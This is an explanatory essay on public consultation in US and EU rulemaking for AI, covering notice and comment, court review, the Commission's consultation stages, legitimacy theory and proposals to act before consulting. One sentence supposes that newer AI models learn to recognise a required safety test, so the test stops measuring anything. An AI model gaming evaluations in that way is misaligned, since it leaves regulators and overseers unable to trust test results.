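# Public consultation and procedural legitimacy in AI rulemaking

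## How AI rules are made and when the public is heard

Public consultation is the stage of rulemaking at which a government publishes a draft and accepts comments from anyone, usually before the rule becomes binding. In the United States, federal agencies consult under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. In the European Union, the European Commission, the EU's executive, consults under a broad treaty duty and its own guidelines, the Better Regulation rules. Both systems now handle rules for artificial intelligence. Supporters expect consultation to produce better rules and make the public more willing to accept them. Doubters think it mostly takes up time, or that it favours whoever can afford to take part. Balla and Bunea (2026) describe in *No Further Comment* how the Commission and the Trump administration both took steps in 2025 and early 2026 to hear the public less.

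### Why the detail comes from agencies

A legislature can decide that the most capable AI models deserve extra checks, but with a few hundred members, limited time and few engineers, it will find it harder to decide which models those are and to update that decision as the technology changes. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on some general-purpose AI models (models that can perform many different tasks, such as large language models) because of the "systemic risk" they carry. It presumes that a model carries this risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Because such a threshold quickly becomes outdated, the European Parliament and the member states used the same article to give the Commission the power to change it.

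Legislators also leave gaps on purpose, or because a majority could agree only on a vague word. The AI Act, for example, requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and someone else has to work out what that means for a program that reads X-rays.

American agencies often regulate AI under statutes older than the technology. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars discrimination in health programmes that take federal money, but does not mention software. In August 2022 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed, without new legislation, to apply it to clinical algorithms, the programs that help doctors and hospitals decide who gets which treatment. An agency can do this only within the powers that a statute gives it, and since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges no longer defer to an agency's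 reading of an unclear statute.

The public does not elect the officials who move a threshold or define an algorithm, and much of the case for consulting people rests on that fact. It also explains why the growth of delegated lawmaking annoys people who otherwise want different things from it. EPICENTER's *Evidence Consultation and Simplicity Improving the Quality of EU Lawmaking* (2026), a think-tank report, includes the complaint that the European Commission's secondary acts pile up without enough scrutiny. The Commission partly agrees. In its policy paper *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (April 2026), it undertook to ask for such powers only where strictly necessary, and reported that it had pushed back about 30% of the secondary acts planned for that year.

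### The American procedure

US agencies ordinarily make rules through notice and comment, which Congress laid down in section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act. Lawyers call this informal rulemaking, although it can take years, to distinguish it from formal rulemaking, in which the agency holds something close to a trial. Agencies avoid the formal process whenever they can. Open Casebook's *Rulemaking (APA Section 553)* gives the example of hearings on peanut butter that lasted almost four months and produced a transcript of 7,736 pages.

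Notice and comment starts when an agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice includes the agency's legal authority and either the text of the rule or a description of what it would do. Section 553, in the official text on govinfo, then requires the agency to give "interested persons" a chance to send in "written data, views, or arguments". In practice, anyone can comment. The agency decides whether to hold a hearing as well. Section 553 sets no minimum length for the comment period, and agencies commonly allow thirty or sixty days. The health department allowed sixty days and received more than 85,000 comments, but these covered the whole rule, and the part on algorithms was a small piece of it.

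The agency must then consider the comments it has received. Section 553 requires only a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose, but courts also require the agency to respond to significant comments. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz 2026) summarises this requirement. A comment is significant, roughly, if it raises a point that would require a change in the rule if the point were correct. An engineer's evidence that a required test cannot measure what the agency wants it to measure therefore calls for more of a response than ten thousand comments that only express dislike of the rule. The agency must either change the test or explain why the engineer is wrong. It publishes these explanations in a preamble that is often far longer than the rule.

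The agency then publishes a final rule, as the health department did in May 2024. Commenters had asked what "clinical algorithms" covered, and the final rule instead uses the term "patient care decision support tools" and defines it. An agency may revise its draft in this way, but courts require the final rule to be a logical outgrowth of the draft, so that the public had fair notice of it.

The last step is optional: someone harmed by the rule can sue. That possibility gives the agency a reason to take the earlier steps seriously. Judges review whether the agency had the authority to make the rule, followed the required steps and gave reasons that answer the serious objections, but not whether the rule is wise. If the agency fell short, they can vacate, or cancel, the rule. An official may dismiss a detailed comment, but a judge may read it years later and ask why the agency had no answer.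 Companies and advocacy groups with good lawyers write their comments with that judge in mind.

Hart-Curran and Kranz point out that an agency that wants to change or repeal a rule must follow the same process it used to make the rule. This prevents a new administration from simply striking out its predecessor's AI safeguards, but it also prevents an agency from quickly replacing a two-year-old definition that has become outdated. The Act has exceptions, including one for "good cause", and much of the current litigation is about how broad they are.

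### The Commission's stages

In the EU, the Commission has a near-monopoly on proposing legislation, which the Parliament and the Council of national ministers then amend and adopt. Most of the public's chances to comment therefore come early, while officials are still deciding what to propose.

Balla and Bunea describe the usual order of consultation at the European Commission. The Commission opens with a call for evidence, which lasts four weeks. According to its *'Better regulation' toolbox 2023* (2023), the call consists of a document describing the initiative and, where needed, a questionnaire. The questionnaire is the main public consultation and stays open online for twelve weeks. Officials then draft the law, normally together with an impact assessment, a published study of the law's likely effects and of the alternatives. After the commissioners adopt the proposal, the Commission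 posts it for another eight weeks of comment.

The public has less time to comment on secondary acts, which the Commission publishes in draft for four weeks. These are either delegated acts, which add to or amend parts of an existing law, or implementing acts, which make sure that member states apply a law in the same way.

Together these periods give a new law twenty-four weeks of open comment and a delegated act four weeks. If the Commission wanted to move the 10²⁵ threshold, the public would normally have a month to react. For a new law, sixteen of the twenty-four weeks come before there is any legal text, so people are commenting on a plan. American commenters usually start from a draft and can object to specific wording. Europeans have a better chance of influencing whether there should be a law at all, but are less likely to catch a bad definition.

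Commenters also get less of a response in the EU than in the US. The Better Regulation guidelines require the Commission to publish a factual summary within eight weeks of a public consultation, but neither the guidelines nor the treaty contains anything like the American duty to answer each significant point. An opinion piece in Euronews (2026) calls for something in between, a synopsis that pairs the most common arguments with the Commission's replies.

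The EU's sanctions for inadequate consultation are also weaker than those in the US. Article 11(3) of the Treaty on European Union obliges the Commission to carry out "broad consultations with parties concerned", but the Commission's own guidelines set the stages and their lengths. When the Commission rushed out a series of proposals in 2025 with little or no consultation, the complaints went to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration but can only make recommendations. The Ombudsman found against the Commission in November 2025. Alberto Alemanno's *Deregulating Better Regulation* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) reports that the Commission conceded failures of transparency but kept the proposals. A US agency that lost a comparable case in court would risk having the rule set aside. More broadly, Alemanno worries that a treaty duty is becoming something the Commission can adjust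 to suit the politics of the moment.

The stages are changing. In its April 2026 paper, the European Commission said that it would try to consult the public only once on each initiative, through either a call for evidence or a questionnaire, and that it might cut the twelve weeks by up to six where it also consults in other ways. It gave repetition and fatigue among respondents as reasons. The new approach took effect immediately, but at the end of August the Commission's *Better regulation* page still listed the November 2021 guidelines as current. A revision is due. *Commission reply on Better Regulation offers little reassurance to civil society*, a statement from EEB, a federation of environmental organisations, quotes civil society groups that expect the details of the revision to matter more than any assurance given so far. They are probably right, since the Commission could end up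 shortening consultations almost never or almost always.

The call for evidence on this reform gives some idea of who responds to consultations. It drew 288 submissions from 27 countries, including 100 from business associations, 22 from companies, 65 from NGOs and 29 from individual EU citizens. Under the 2021 guidelines, officials should seek a whole spectrum of views so that no one constituency skews the conclusions. In *By Invitation Only*, a report for Transparency International EU, Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) object that the revised framework sets no requirements of balance or transparency for the smaller, targeted meetings that increasingly replace open consultation.

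### Guidance, codes and standards

An AI company's lawyers spend much of their time on texts that are not binding rules, and the public is consulted much more on some of these texts than on others.

Guidance explains how an authority interprets the law or plans to use its powers. It does not bind courts, but companies can use it to predict what the regulator will argue if they ignore it. Section 553 allows US agencies to issue interpretive rules and general statements of policy without public comment, though some agencies seek comments anyway. The National Institute of Standards and Technology took comments on successive drafts of its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies, before publishing it in January 2023. The European Commission also held a four-week consultation in late 2024 before issuing its guidelines on the AI practices that the AI Act prohibits.

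Under the AI Act, a code of practice is a voluntary text that companies can follow to show that they meet the Act's duties for general-purpose AI models. The four-week and twelve-week consultation periods do not apply to it. The Commission's AI Office may invite model developers and national authorities to take part in the drafting, and academics, civil society groups and other experts may support it. Consultation on a code therefore means taking part in the process, which gives those included a larger role than people who comment on a draft rule.

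Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write, mostly at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the corresponding EU law. These standards are supposed to define what the AI Act means by "appropriate" accuracy. Expert committees draft them, and national standards bodies then put the drafts out for public comment, typically for about three months. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) gives six years as the average time to set a standard, which the Commission proposed in October 2026 to cut to four. The AI Act itself took a little over three years from proposal to entry into force. If standards are late, the Commission can instead adopt common specifications, which under the AI Act are implementing acts and so have a shorter public consultation.

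The law guarantees the broadest public consultation on binding rules, but a text's legal force doesn't always match its practical effect. A developer of medical software may find that a non-binding standard it hadn't heard of before publication determines most of what its engineers have to do.

### Input, throughput and output

Political scientists distinguish three kinds of legitimacy that consultation might add to a rule. Fritz Scharpf, writing about the EU in the 1990s, separated two grounds on which people might accept a government's decisions. Input legitimacy comes from citizens taking part in the decision, above all through elections. Output legitimacy comes from the decision solving the problem it was meant to solve. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which concerns the process between participation and results, including whether the people making the decision work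 competently and openly, answer for what they do and listen to those affected.

The AI Act has input legitimacy because the elected European Parliament voted for it in March 2024, by 523 votes to 46. The American rule on patient care tools gained throughput legitimacy because the government published a draft, took comments for sixty days and answered them in writing. The 10²⁵ threshold depends on output legitimacy. If a model trained with a tenth of that computation proves just as dangerous, the threshold is a bad one, however many people the Commission consulted about it.

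Procedural legitimacy is the acceptability a rule gains from how it was made rather than from what it achieves, and it corresponds most closely to throughput. Schmidt thought that a government can sometimes trade input against output, as when voters put up with a remote institution because it delivers results. She also thought that more good procedure does not make up for a shortage of either, while visibly bad procedure damages both. If that is right, consultation does more to protect a rule's legitimacy than to increase it. Balla and Bunea are more hopeful about the positive effect, but say only that public comment can "potentially" improve transparency, policy and democratic legitimacy. "Legitimate" can mean that people ought to accept a rule, as philosophers use the word, or that they do accept it, as pollsters use it, and consultation could achieve one without the other.

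There are roughly three views on public consultation about AI rules. One is that officials should hear the public before a rule takes effect, because commenters know things that officials do not and because rules made this way last. Another is that AI moves too fast for this, so officials should act first and take comments afterwards. The third is that open comment mainly serves companies with the staff to use it, and so contributes to regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation in its own favour. Much of the disagreement depends on facts that can be checked: how long consultation takes, when officials may skip it, which comments change final texts, how far a final rule may depart from its draft, and whether being consulted makes anyone accept the result.

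## The case for consulting before a rule takes effect

People who want officials to consult the public before a rule takes effect usually give four independent reasons. Outsiders know things that officials do not. Officials make better-reasoned decisions when they have to answer objections in writing. Nobody elects the people who write the rules, so they need some other mandate from the public. And rules made this way are hard to reverse, which lets companies plan. The political scientists Balla and Bunea rely on most of these reasons, while lawyers and judges have developed the second. Balla and Bunea don't defend every existing comment period, and they concede that public comment takes a lot of time, sometimes does little for anyone, and is "not sacrosanct".

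### What officials don't know

Officials cannot foresee everything a rule will do, which was part of the U.S. Supreme Court's reasoning in *Azar v. Allina Health Services* (2019). The case concerned Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that mainly serves older people. In 2014 officials posted a spreadsheet online that applied a new way of calculating payments to hospitals with many poor patients, without consulting the hospitals first. The government valued the policy at between $3 billion and $4 billion over nine years. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the Court that notice and comment gives people fair warning and an opportunity to be heard, and gives the agency "a chance to avoid errors and make a more informed decision". He added that in a programme of that size, even minor changes can affect millions of people in ways that regulators find hard to anticipate.

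The case for consulting early is that a rule works only if its drafters have the facts right, and some of those facts are known mainly to people outside government, such as engineers, nurses or the people an AI system will judge. Officials often don't know which facts they are missing, so they have to invite comments openly instead of consulting only experts they select. A mistake also costs less to fix in a draft than in a rule that companies have already spent money obeying. *A People-centered, Power-conscious Regulatory Democracy Balancing Distributive Justice and Delivery Efficacy* (Goodwin, 2026) borrows the philosopher John Dewey's image of a shoe whose wearer knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it.

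Commenters also need to see the evidence. In *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977), a federal appeals court considered a Food and Drug Administration rule on heating and salting smoked fish to prevent botulism. The agency had not published the research behind the rule. Whitefish processors objected that the treatment would ruin their product. Only eight cases of botulism from smoked whitefish had been reported between 1899 and 1964, all from vacuum packs, which the industry had since abandoned. The judges held the rule invalid for whitefish sold without vacuum packing. They wrote that keeping the data from commenters was "akin to rejecting comment altogether".

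AI strengthens this argument but also complicates it. The companies that build large models hold most of the technical facts about them, including how they were trained, what internal tests found, and what went wrong after release. An official who wants to require a test for a dangerous ability needs to know whether the test works and what it costs, and can hardly find out without asking the developers. But the developers will also have to follow the rule, and an outsider who doubts their figures usually has nothing to check them against, whereas anyone could count cases of botulism. The *Nova Scotia* judges also let agencies withhold trade secrets and national security material, and much of the evidence about advanced models would fall into one of those categories.

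Defenders reply that without open comment officials still hear from companies, but less publicly. Balla and Bunea give the example of proposals the Commission rushed out in 2025. For these it relied partly on targeted online meetings, some of them called "reality checks", and most participants came from interest organisations. In an open consultation, a rival developer, an academic or a hospital that bought the software can contradict a company on the record. AI companies do have rivals with opposite interests, since a firm that gives its models away will seldom want the same rule as one that sells access. This seems a good argument against consulting in private. It is weaker where only one company has the facts, because officials then need a legal power to demand the data, which a comment period does not give them.

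### Reasons that a judge can check

The duty to answer comments is meant to prevent officials from collecting useful comments and leaving them unread. Its defenders assume that people think harder about an objection when they have to publish a reply, and that they reply more carefully when a judge can cancel the rule for a bad answer. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts must set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise ...".

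The modern reading of those words comes largely from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to install protection that works without action by the driver, either airbags or seatbelts that fasten themselves. Its road safety agency expected airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them, and owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them that way. The agency, by then under a new president, repealed the requirement, concluding that it would cost about $1 billion and might bring hardly any safety benefit, and insurance companies sued.

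All nine justices agreed that the agency had mishandled the airbags. If people were going to detach the belts, the obvious alternative was to require airbags, which the agency still considered effective, but its explanation for the repeal did not mention that option. Lawyers defending the repeal offered reasons in court, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars. The justices refused to consider them because a court can uphold a rule only on the reasons the agency gave when it acted. The Court split five to four on the belts. The majority thought the agency had overlooked inertia, since an automatic belt keeps working once someone reattaches it, while an ordinary belt must be fastened on every trip.

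Under Justice Byron White's opinion, an agency normally fails the test if it has relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or has "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem". It also normally fails if its explanation runs counter to the evidence or is so implausible that expertise cannot account for it. White called this review narrow, and the Court sent the question back to the agency rather than ordering anyone to install airbags.

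Comments can bring an important aspect of the problem to the agency's attention, and if the agency does not respond, a court can conclude that it did not consider the point. The *Nova Scotia* judges had already reasoned in much this way. The Food and Drug Administration had answered neither the processors' warning nor another federal agency's suggestion to use lower temperatures with added salt and nitrite.

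The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) is a recent example. The Environmental Protection Agency proposed a single plan to cut ozone pollution from 23 states and chose the most cost-effective controls on the assumption that all 23 would take part. Commenters warned that the calculation could change if some states dropped out. The final plan included a clause that kept it in force for any remaining states, but the agency did not explain why the same controls would still make sense. Twelve states did drop out, and they accounted for more than 70% of the emissions that the plan was meant to address. The justices voted five to four to suspend the plan for the states and companies that had challenged it, because the agency had given no reasoned response to the commenters' concern.

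Suppose an American agency proposed to regulate AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and a commenter showed that developers could get the same abilities from a smaller model by letting it compute for longer on each question. The agency could keep its threshold but would have to explain why it did so despite the objection, whereas the European Commission could leave the comment unanswered.

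A duty to give well-evidenced reasons need not favour doing nothing, even when the technology changes every few months. In *State Farm*, White accepted that the available data often do not settle a question and that officials must then use their judgement. But they may not justify a decision merely by reciting the words "substantial uncertainty". An agency could therefore set a threshold on thin evidence, provided it explained what it knew, what it did not, and why it chose that number.

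In the United States, a more serious difficulty is that the duty to answer comes more from the courts than from the words of the Act, as a commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation noted. The justices in *Ohio* took the duty for granted, but Pierce (2026) warns in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* that a Supreme Court majority committed to the literal text of statutes could overrule *State Farm*. When Congress passed the Act in 1946, the Court's most recent decision on the test, from 1935, had upheld a rule because the government's lawyer could suggest a plausible justification for it. Brett Kavanaugh, now a justice, wrote as an appeals judge in 2008 that the related duty to disclose data "cannot be squared with the text". Pierce finds this persuasive as a reading of the Act but hopes the Court will not follow it, because he thinks the practical results would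 be terrible.

### A warrant for unelected officials

Some choices in a technical rule are value judgments. A welfare office can often make a fraud-detection program catch more cheats only by letting it accuse more honest people, and engineers can't determine the right balance from the data. Balla and Bunea write more generally that officials make "value judgments that affect large numbers of lives and livelihoods" as well as legal and administrative decisions.

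One argument for consultation is that people should have some say in the rules that bind them. They have a say in legislation because they elect the legislators, but they do not elect the officials who fill in the details, and some of those details are value judgements. Those officials should therefore hear from the people affected before deciding. On this view, a mass comment campaign, in which one group organises many near-identical comments, is useful even if it adds no facts, because it lets people express a preference in a process that experts otherwise dominate.

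Goodwin notes that scholars have never agreed on why participation makes rules legitimate. Pluralists see participation as a contest among interests that produces something close to the common good if everyone has a fair chance to take part. Civic republicans think legitimacy comes from giving reasons and deliberating. Goodwin prefers a third theory, agonism, which holds that many disagreements are permanent and that an outcome is legitimate if the losers keep a realistic chance of overturning it. Agonism seems more believable for something like police use of face recognition, where the two sides disagree about privacy itself.

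Elected politicians can also give a policy legitimacy, and they may want less consultation. In his partial dissent in *State Farm*, Justice William Rehnquist thought that a change of administration "brought about by the people casting their votes" was a perfectly reasonable basis for rethinking a policy. Similarly, as Balla and Bunea acknowledge, the European Commission was responding to the national leaders in the European Council, who asked it in June and October 2025 to simplify EU law and make policy faster. The best reply from defenders of consultation is that elections are a crude way to settle details, because voters choose a government on dozens of issues at once and hardly any of them will have considered the error rate of a fraud program.

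The objection that commenters are not the public is harder to answer. Few of the submissions on the Commission's own consultation reform came from individual citizens. AI makes the problem worse, because rejected job applicants may never learn that software rejected them and so have no reason to look for a draft rule about it. Goodwin largely accepts the objection. He argues that by the time a draft appears, officials have already settled what the problem is and which solutions to consider, and the remaining questions are mostly too technical for ordinary people. He wants agencies to seek people out earlier, when officials are still deciding which problems deserve a rule, and leave the technical questions for later. His argument supports participation more than it supports comment periods. A comment period alone gives people a right to be heard, which is much less than consent, and whether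 it makes them more willing to accept the result is an empirical question.

### Rules that firms can plan around

An agency must ordinarily follow the same procedure to repeal a rule as to make it. Critics see this as part of ossification, their term for rulemaking so slow and burdensome that agencies avoid it. Nielson (2018), in *Sticky Regulations*, argues that this slowness is also useful.

Governments often need companies to spend money now for a return that comes years later. When deciding whether to invest, a company discounts that return for the risk that the rules will change first. An agency cannot contract to leave its rule alone, and the Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *FCC v. Fox* made clear that new officials may reverse a policy if they acknowledge the change and give good reasons. But if the procedure for reversing a rule takes years, companies can rely on the rule for at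 least that long, because courts enforce the procedure and a new agency head can't waive it.

Suppose a company could build a $50 million laboratory to audit medical AI and would earn $10 million a year for as long as a rule required audits. If a new administration could cancel the rule with a signature after four years, the company would take in only $40 million, so it would not build the laboratory. If cancelling the rule took another two years of notices, comments and replies, the company would take in $60 million, more than the laboratory cost.

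Nielson argues in *Optimal Ossification* (2018) that delay gives the public time to respond to the most significant rules, and that public confidence can fall when the law changes too quickly. Balla and Bunea use this point to criticize governments that cut consultation in the name of competitiveness. If investors need stable policy, they argue, rushing rules through may discourage the growth it was meant to produce.

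American AI policy has already had one such reversal. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI took effect without a comment period, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office. The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't cover the president. Pierce would like courts to demand reasons from presidents too, because he fears that national policy will reverse every four to eight years, but he concedes that no statute requires presidents to give them.

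Durability also protects bad rules. If an agency required a safety test that newer models had learned to recognise, companies might go on paying for it for years after it had stopped measuring anything, and the laboratories that sold the test would file comments defending it. Nielson admits that an agency cannot have both long-term trustworthiness and short-term flexibility. This trade-off looks worse for AI than for the car industry. AI developers replace their models too often to care much about a ten-year horizon, so the benefit of durable rules goes mainly to others, such as hospitals and auditors.

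Defenders reply that an obsolete rule should be the easiest kind to repeal, because the agency will have good reasons. White wrote in *State Farm* that agencies need "ample latitude" to adapt their rules to changing circumstances, and held them to the same test whether they were adding regulation or removing it. Defenders also suggest planning the change in advance. Wansley, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis as a Commitment Device*, proposes that an agency should name a stricter rule when it adopts the first one, and commit to switching once someone credibly demonstrates that the benefits justify the costs. For AI, commenters could then argue once about what should trigger a new threshold, and companies would know what to expect. Wansley's scheme only tightens rules, though, so dropping a pointless test would need a trigger for loosening them.

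The procedure also may not provide much stability. The government imposed, amended, rescinded, reimposed and again rescinded the car safety requirement in *State Farm* over about 60 rulemaking notices. Nielson has described similar reversals in internet regulation, where the same appeals court upheld a move towards heavier rules in 2016 and largely upheld the reverse move three years later.

The durability argument also fits badly with defenders' claim that consultation needn't take long. In Nielson's account, companies feel safe because repeal is slow, so a faster procedure would protect them less. Pierce, who has long complained that rulemaking takes too much time, avoids this problem by arguing that courts should let a government change direction only when it can support the change with reasons and evidence. A thirty-day comment period would be compatible with that standard, but the protection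 would depend on courts continuing to apply *State Farm*.

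## The case for acting first and consulting afterwards

Some critics of consultation would have officials put a rule into force first and take comments while it operates. They criticize the feature that defenders of consultation value most, the duty to answer objections under threat of a lawsuit. American law already allows agencies to act first through the interim final rule. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026), such a rule takes effect immediately, without prior comment, and opponents can challenge it in court. Seidenfeld (2023), in the Administrative Law Review, defends this approach because the public gets the rule quickly and the agency can still amend it in response to later comments.

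### Why agencies avoid making rules

Every comment could become grounds for a lawsuit. A challenger needs to find only one serious objection that the agency failed to answer properly, so the agency has to answer all of them. If a rule draws fifty serious objections and each answer has a 98% chance of satisfying a judge, the chance that all fifty do is only about 36%, assuming the answers succeed or fail independently. Real judges are more forgiving, but agency lawyers have to plan for strict ones. So officials read everything, gather more studies and write longer explanations. Each rule takes more work, so the same staff makes fewer rules and hesitates to reopen old ones.

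Critics think that procedural requirements ossify rulemaking. McGarity (1992), in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, argued that notice and comment had become so laden with extra procedures, required analyses and outside review that agencies were looking for ways around it. An agency can issue guidance without having to take comments, decide matters one company at a time, or leave a problem alone. McGarity worried that the public has less say in these alternatives, so a procedure meant to involve people could reduce their influence.

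Pierce (2012) adds in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* that officials do much of the work before the comment period starts. Because of the logical outgrowth test and the duty to disclose data, they need something close to a final rule before they consult the public, and the draft of a major rule often runs to hundreds of pages. If he is right, court review partly defeats its own purpose, because officials have less room to change a text they have already written to survive a lawsuit.

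Pierce limits the ossification claim to the roughly one hundred rules a year with the highest stakes. A rule on licensing AI models would almost certainly be one of them. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee 2012) found only weak evidence of ossification in the Interior Department's rules, but Pierce answers that a sample of all rules, most of them uncontroversial, could not reveal it.

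His favourite contrast is with steamboat regulation. In 1852 Congress responded to frequent boiler explosions by creating a board that could make safety rules and license boiler operators. The board had to give reasons, but no court could review what it did. Within five years it had taken the steps that cut explosions by 80%. The modern road safety agency, under full court review, needed almost twenty years for a rule on a single well-known hazard. The comparison is suggestive at best, because everyone could see what a bursting boiler did, whereas people still disagree about which AI models are dangerous and how to tell.

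### Rules for last year's models

The leading AI developers release new models every few months, so a rule that goes through consultation first might describe models that are no longer sold by the time it is final. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) sets out the delays an American agency would face if it licensed AI models. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a significant draft rule, public comment usually takes another 30 to 60 days, and the White House can then take up to 90 more to review the final text. These steps can take up to 240 days in total, not counting the time officials need to write the draft and answer the comments. If the agency wanted developers to fill in standard reports, it would also need a separate approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which could take more than 200 days, and it would have to apply again if it changed the safety requirements.

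In *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism*, a Georgetown University paper, Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2025) call this the "pacing problem". They think even the terms "proposed rule" and "final rule" reflect an unrealistic belief that an agency can get things right in two steps.

Pace alone does not show that officials should act before consulting, because a threshold that goes out of date in eight months does so whether or not anyone commented on it first. It helps more to be able to issue revisions quickly, so Cohen and colleagues propose rules with adjustable settings. To slow the spread of harmful posts, for example, an agency could limit how many times people can repost a message, then raise or lower the limit as it watched the effects. This is risky under current law. In 2020 a federal appeals court vacated a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that set up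 a trial of different fee structures.

### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that governments could change a technology's course cheaply while it is new, but nobody then knows enough about its effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. Nobody could then have predicted the later problems with enough confidence to act on them.

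This dilemma weakens one of the main arguments for consulting early. If nobody knows what a technology will do, a comment period will collect a lot of guesses. People can say much more about a rule once they have lived under it. A hospital could report that a required audit of its diagnostic software keeps missing the same kind of error, which it could hardly have learned from the draft. Meanwhile, waiting for better information gives the technology time to become entrenched, as when employers reorganise their recruitment around a screening program and dismiss the staff who used to read applications.

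Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could detect quickly and reverse cheaply. He did not conclude that they should hurry, and his advice supports a provisional rule only if officials go back and revise it.

### What the Michigan Law Review proposal would change

The boldest recent proposal for avoiding notice and comment is in *Good Cause for Goodness' Sake* (Rosenblum-Sellers, 2025), a student article in the Michigan Law Review. The good cause exception lets an agency skip comment when it would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, and agencies normally claim it for one rule at a time. Rosenblum-Sellers proposes that all agencies claim it for every rule they now make through notice and comment, arguing that technology has made written comment impracticable. Mass comment campaigns are already a burden, and one person with a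 chatbot could send 3,000 comments that make the same point in different words. Officials would have to read them all in case one contained something important.

The agency would still publish a notice of the planned rule, and Congress would not need to pass a law. Instead of taking written comments, officials would publicise the plan widely, on social media and through visits to places such as schools and community centres. They would hold listening sessions in person and online. Some would be open to everyone, and others would let senior or expert participants meet the agency's leaders. Any organisation with a stake could send a suitable representative to the expert sessions. Officials would keep meeting people after the rule took effect. As an alternative to the sessions, Rosenblum-Sellers suggests a website where people could endorse an existing comment instead of sending a copy of it.

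So the proposal would replace a written consultation that judges can check with a mostly spoken one that is much harder to check, rather than postpone consultation. The agency would no longer have to collect and answer a file of comments, the burden that McGarity and Pierce describe. But companies could still sue over a badly reasoned rule, and their lawyers would probably send objections by letter so that a judge could read them.

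Rosenblum-Sellers, who worked at the Commerce Department from 2021 to 2023, saw officials at almost every level phone companies and trade associations to ask what they thought of upcoming rules. If the real consultation happens in those calls, giving up written comments would lose less than it seems. But officials could keep making the calls after written comments ended.

The legal argument looks weak. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 1992 that Congress did not create the exception to bypass notice and comment, and if the exception covered every rule, the ordinary procedure would never be required. Rosenblum-Sellers thinks that today's Supreme Court might be more receptive. Congress could achieve something similar with much less legal doubt. The Institute for Law & AI points out that Congress can authorise an agency to issue interim final rules, or set how often the agency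 must update a definition.

### Opposite uses of the same argument

Rosenblum-Sellers presents the proposal as useful whatever one's politics, and people with opposite aims do want faster procedure. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to repeal regulations they considered unlawful, without comment where the good cause exception allowed it. Barthold, in *Does the Trump Administration Have “Good Cause” to Skip Notice and Comment?*, objects that an agency cannot use the exception to undo a rule it merely regrets. In his 2008 opinion on the duty to disclose data, Brett Kavanaugh complained that courts had turned both regulatory and deregulatory rulemaking into a "laborious, seemingly never-ending process".

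Mark and Scher, who work for organisations concerned with dangerous AI, want speed in order to impose rules. They use licensing as an example without specifically endorsing it as a priority, but they write that Congress must exempt such a scheme from parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, from White House review and from the Paperwork Reduction Act.

Some members of Congress have proposed similar powers. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to the Canary Institute's blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend an AI model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew an order only after making a new finding. Another bipartisan bill, covered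 in Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Notice and comment would not normally apply to these orders because they would target particular systems, but here too the government would act first and hear arguments afterwards.

Cohen and colleagues want quicker rules too, but write that "prioritizing speed for its own sake would be indefensible". They would allow experimental regulation only if Congress had authorised it beforehand.

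### After the rule takes effect

Agencies often seem not to publish the final rule that should follow an interim one, according to *The Good Cause Exemption* (2024), a draft report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on procedure. The interim rule is already binding, so the agency gains little by answering the comments and risks making a new legal mistake. Yates, in *“Good Cause” Is Cause for Concern*, considers it unacceptable to postpone comment until after a major rule is issued, as well as to skip it.

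One reply is to make the rule expire unless the agency renews it, as orders under the FRONTIER Act would. Cohen and colleagues oppose automatic expiry for general rules because they think it would worsen the paralysis, and a company could end a rule it disliked just by delaying its renewal. A court-enforceable deadline for answering the comments seems better, since the rule would stay in force while the agency answered them.

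Acting early can also lock in mistakes. The delay that Nielson defends at least gives officials a chance to notice an error before companies have paid to comply with it. A case from June 2026 supports both sides. The Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter restricting foreign access to some of its models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Even a brief consultation would probably have revealed this problem. But the department sent a second letter a week later exempting certain "trusted partners", sooner than any ordinary comment period would have ended.

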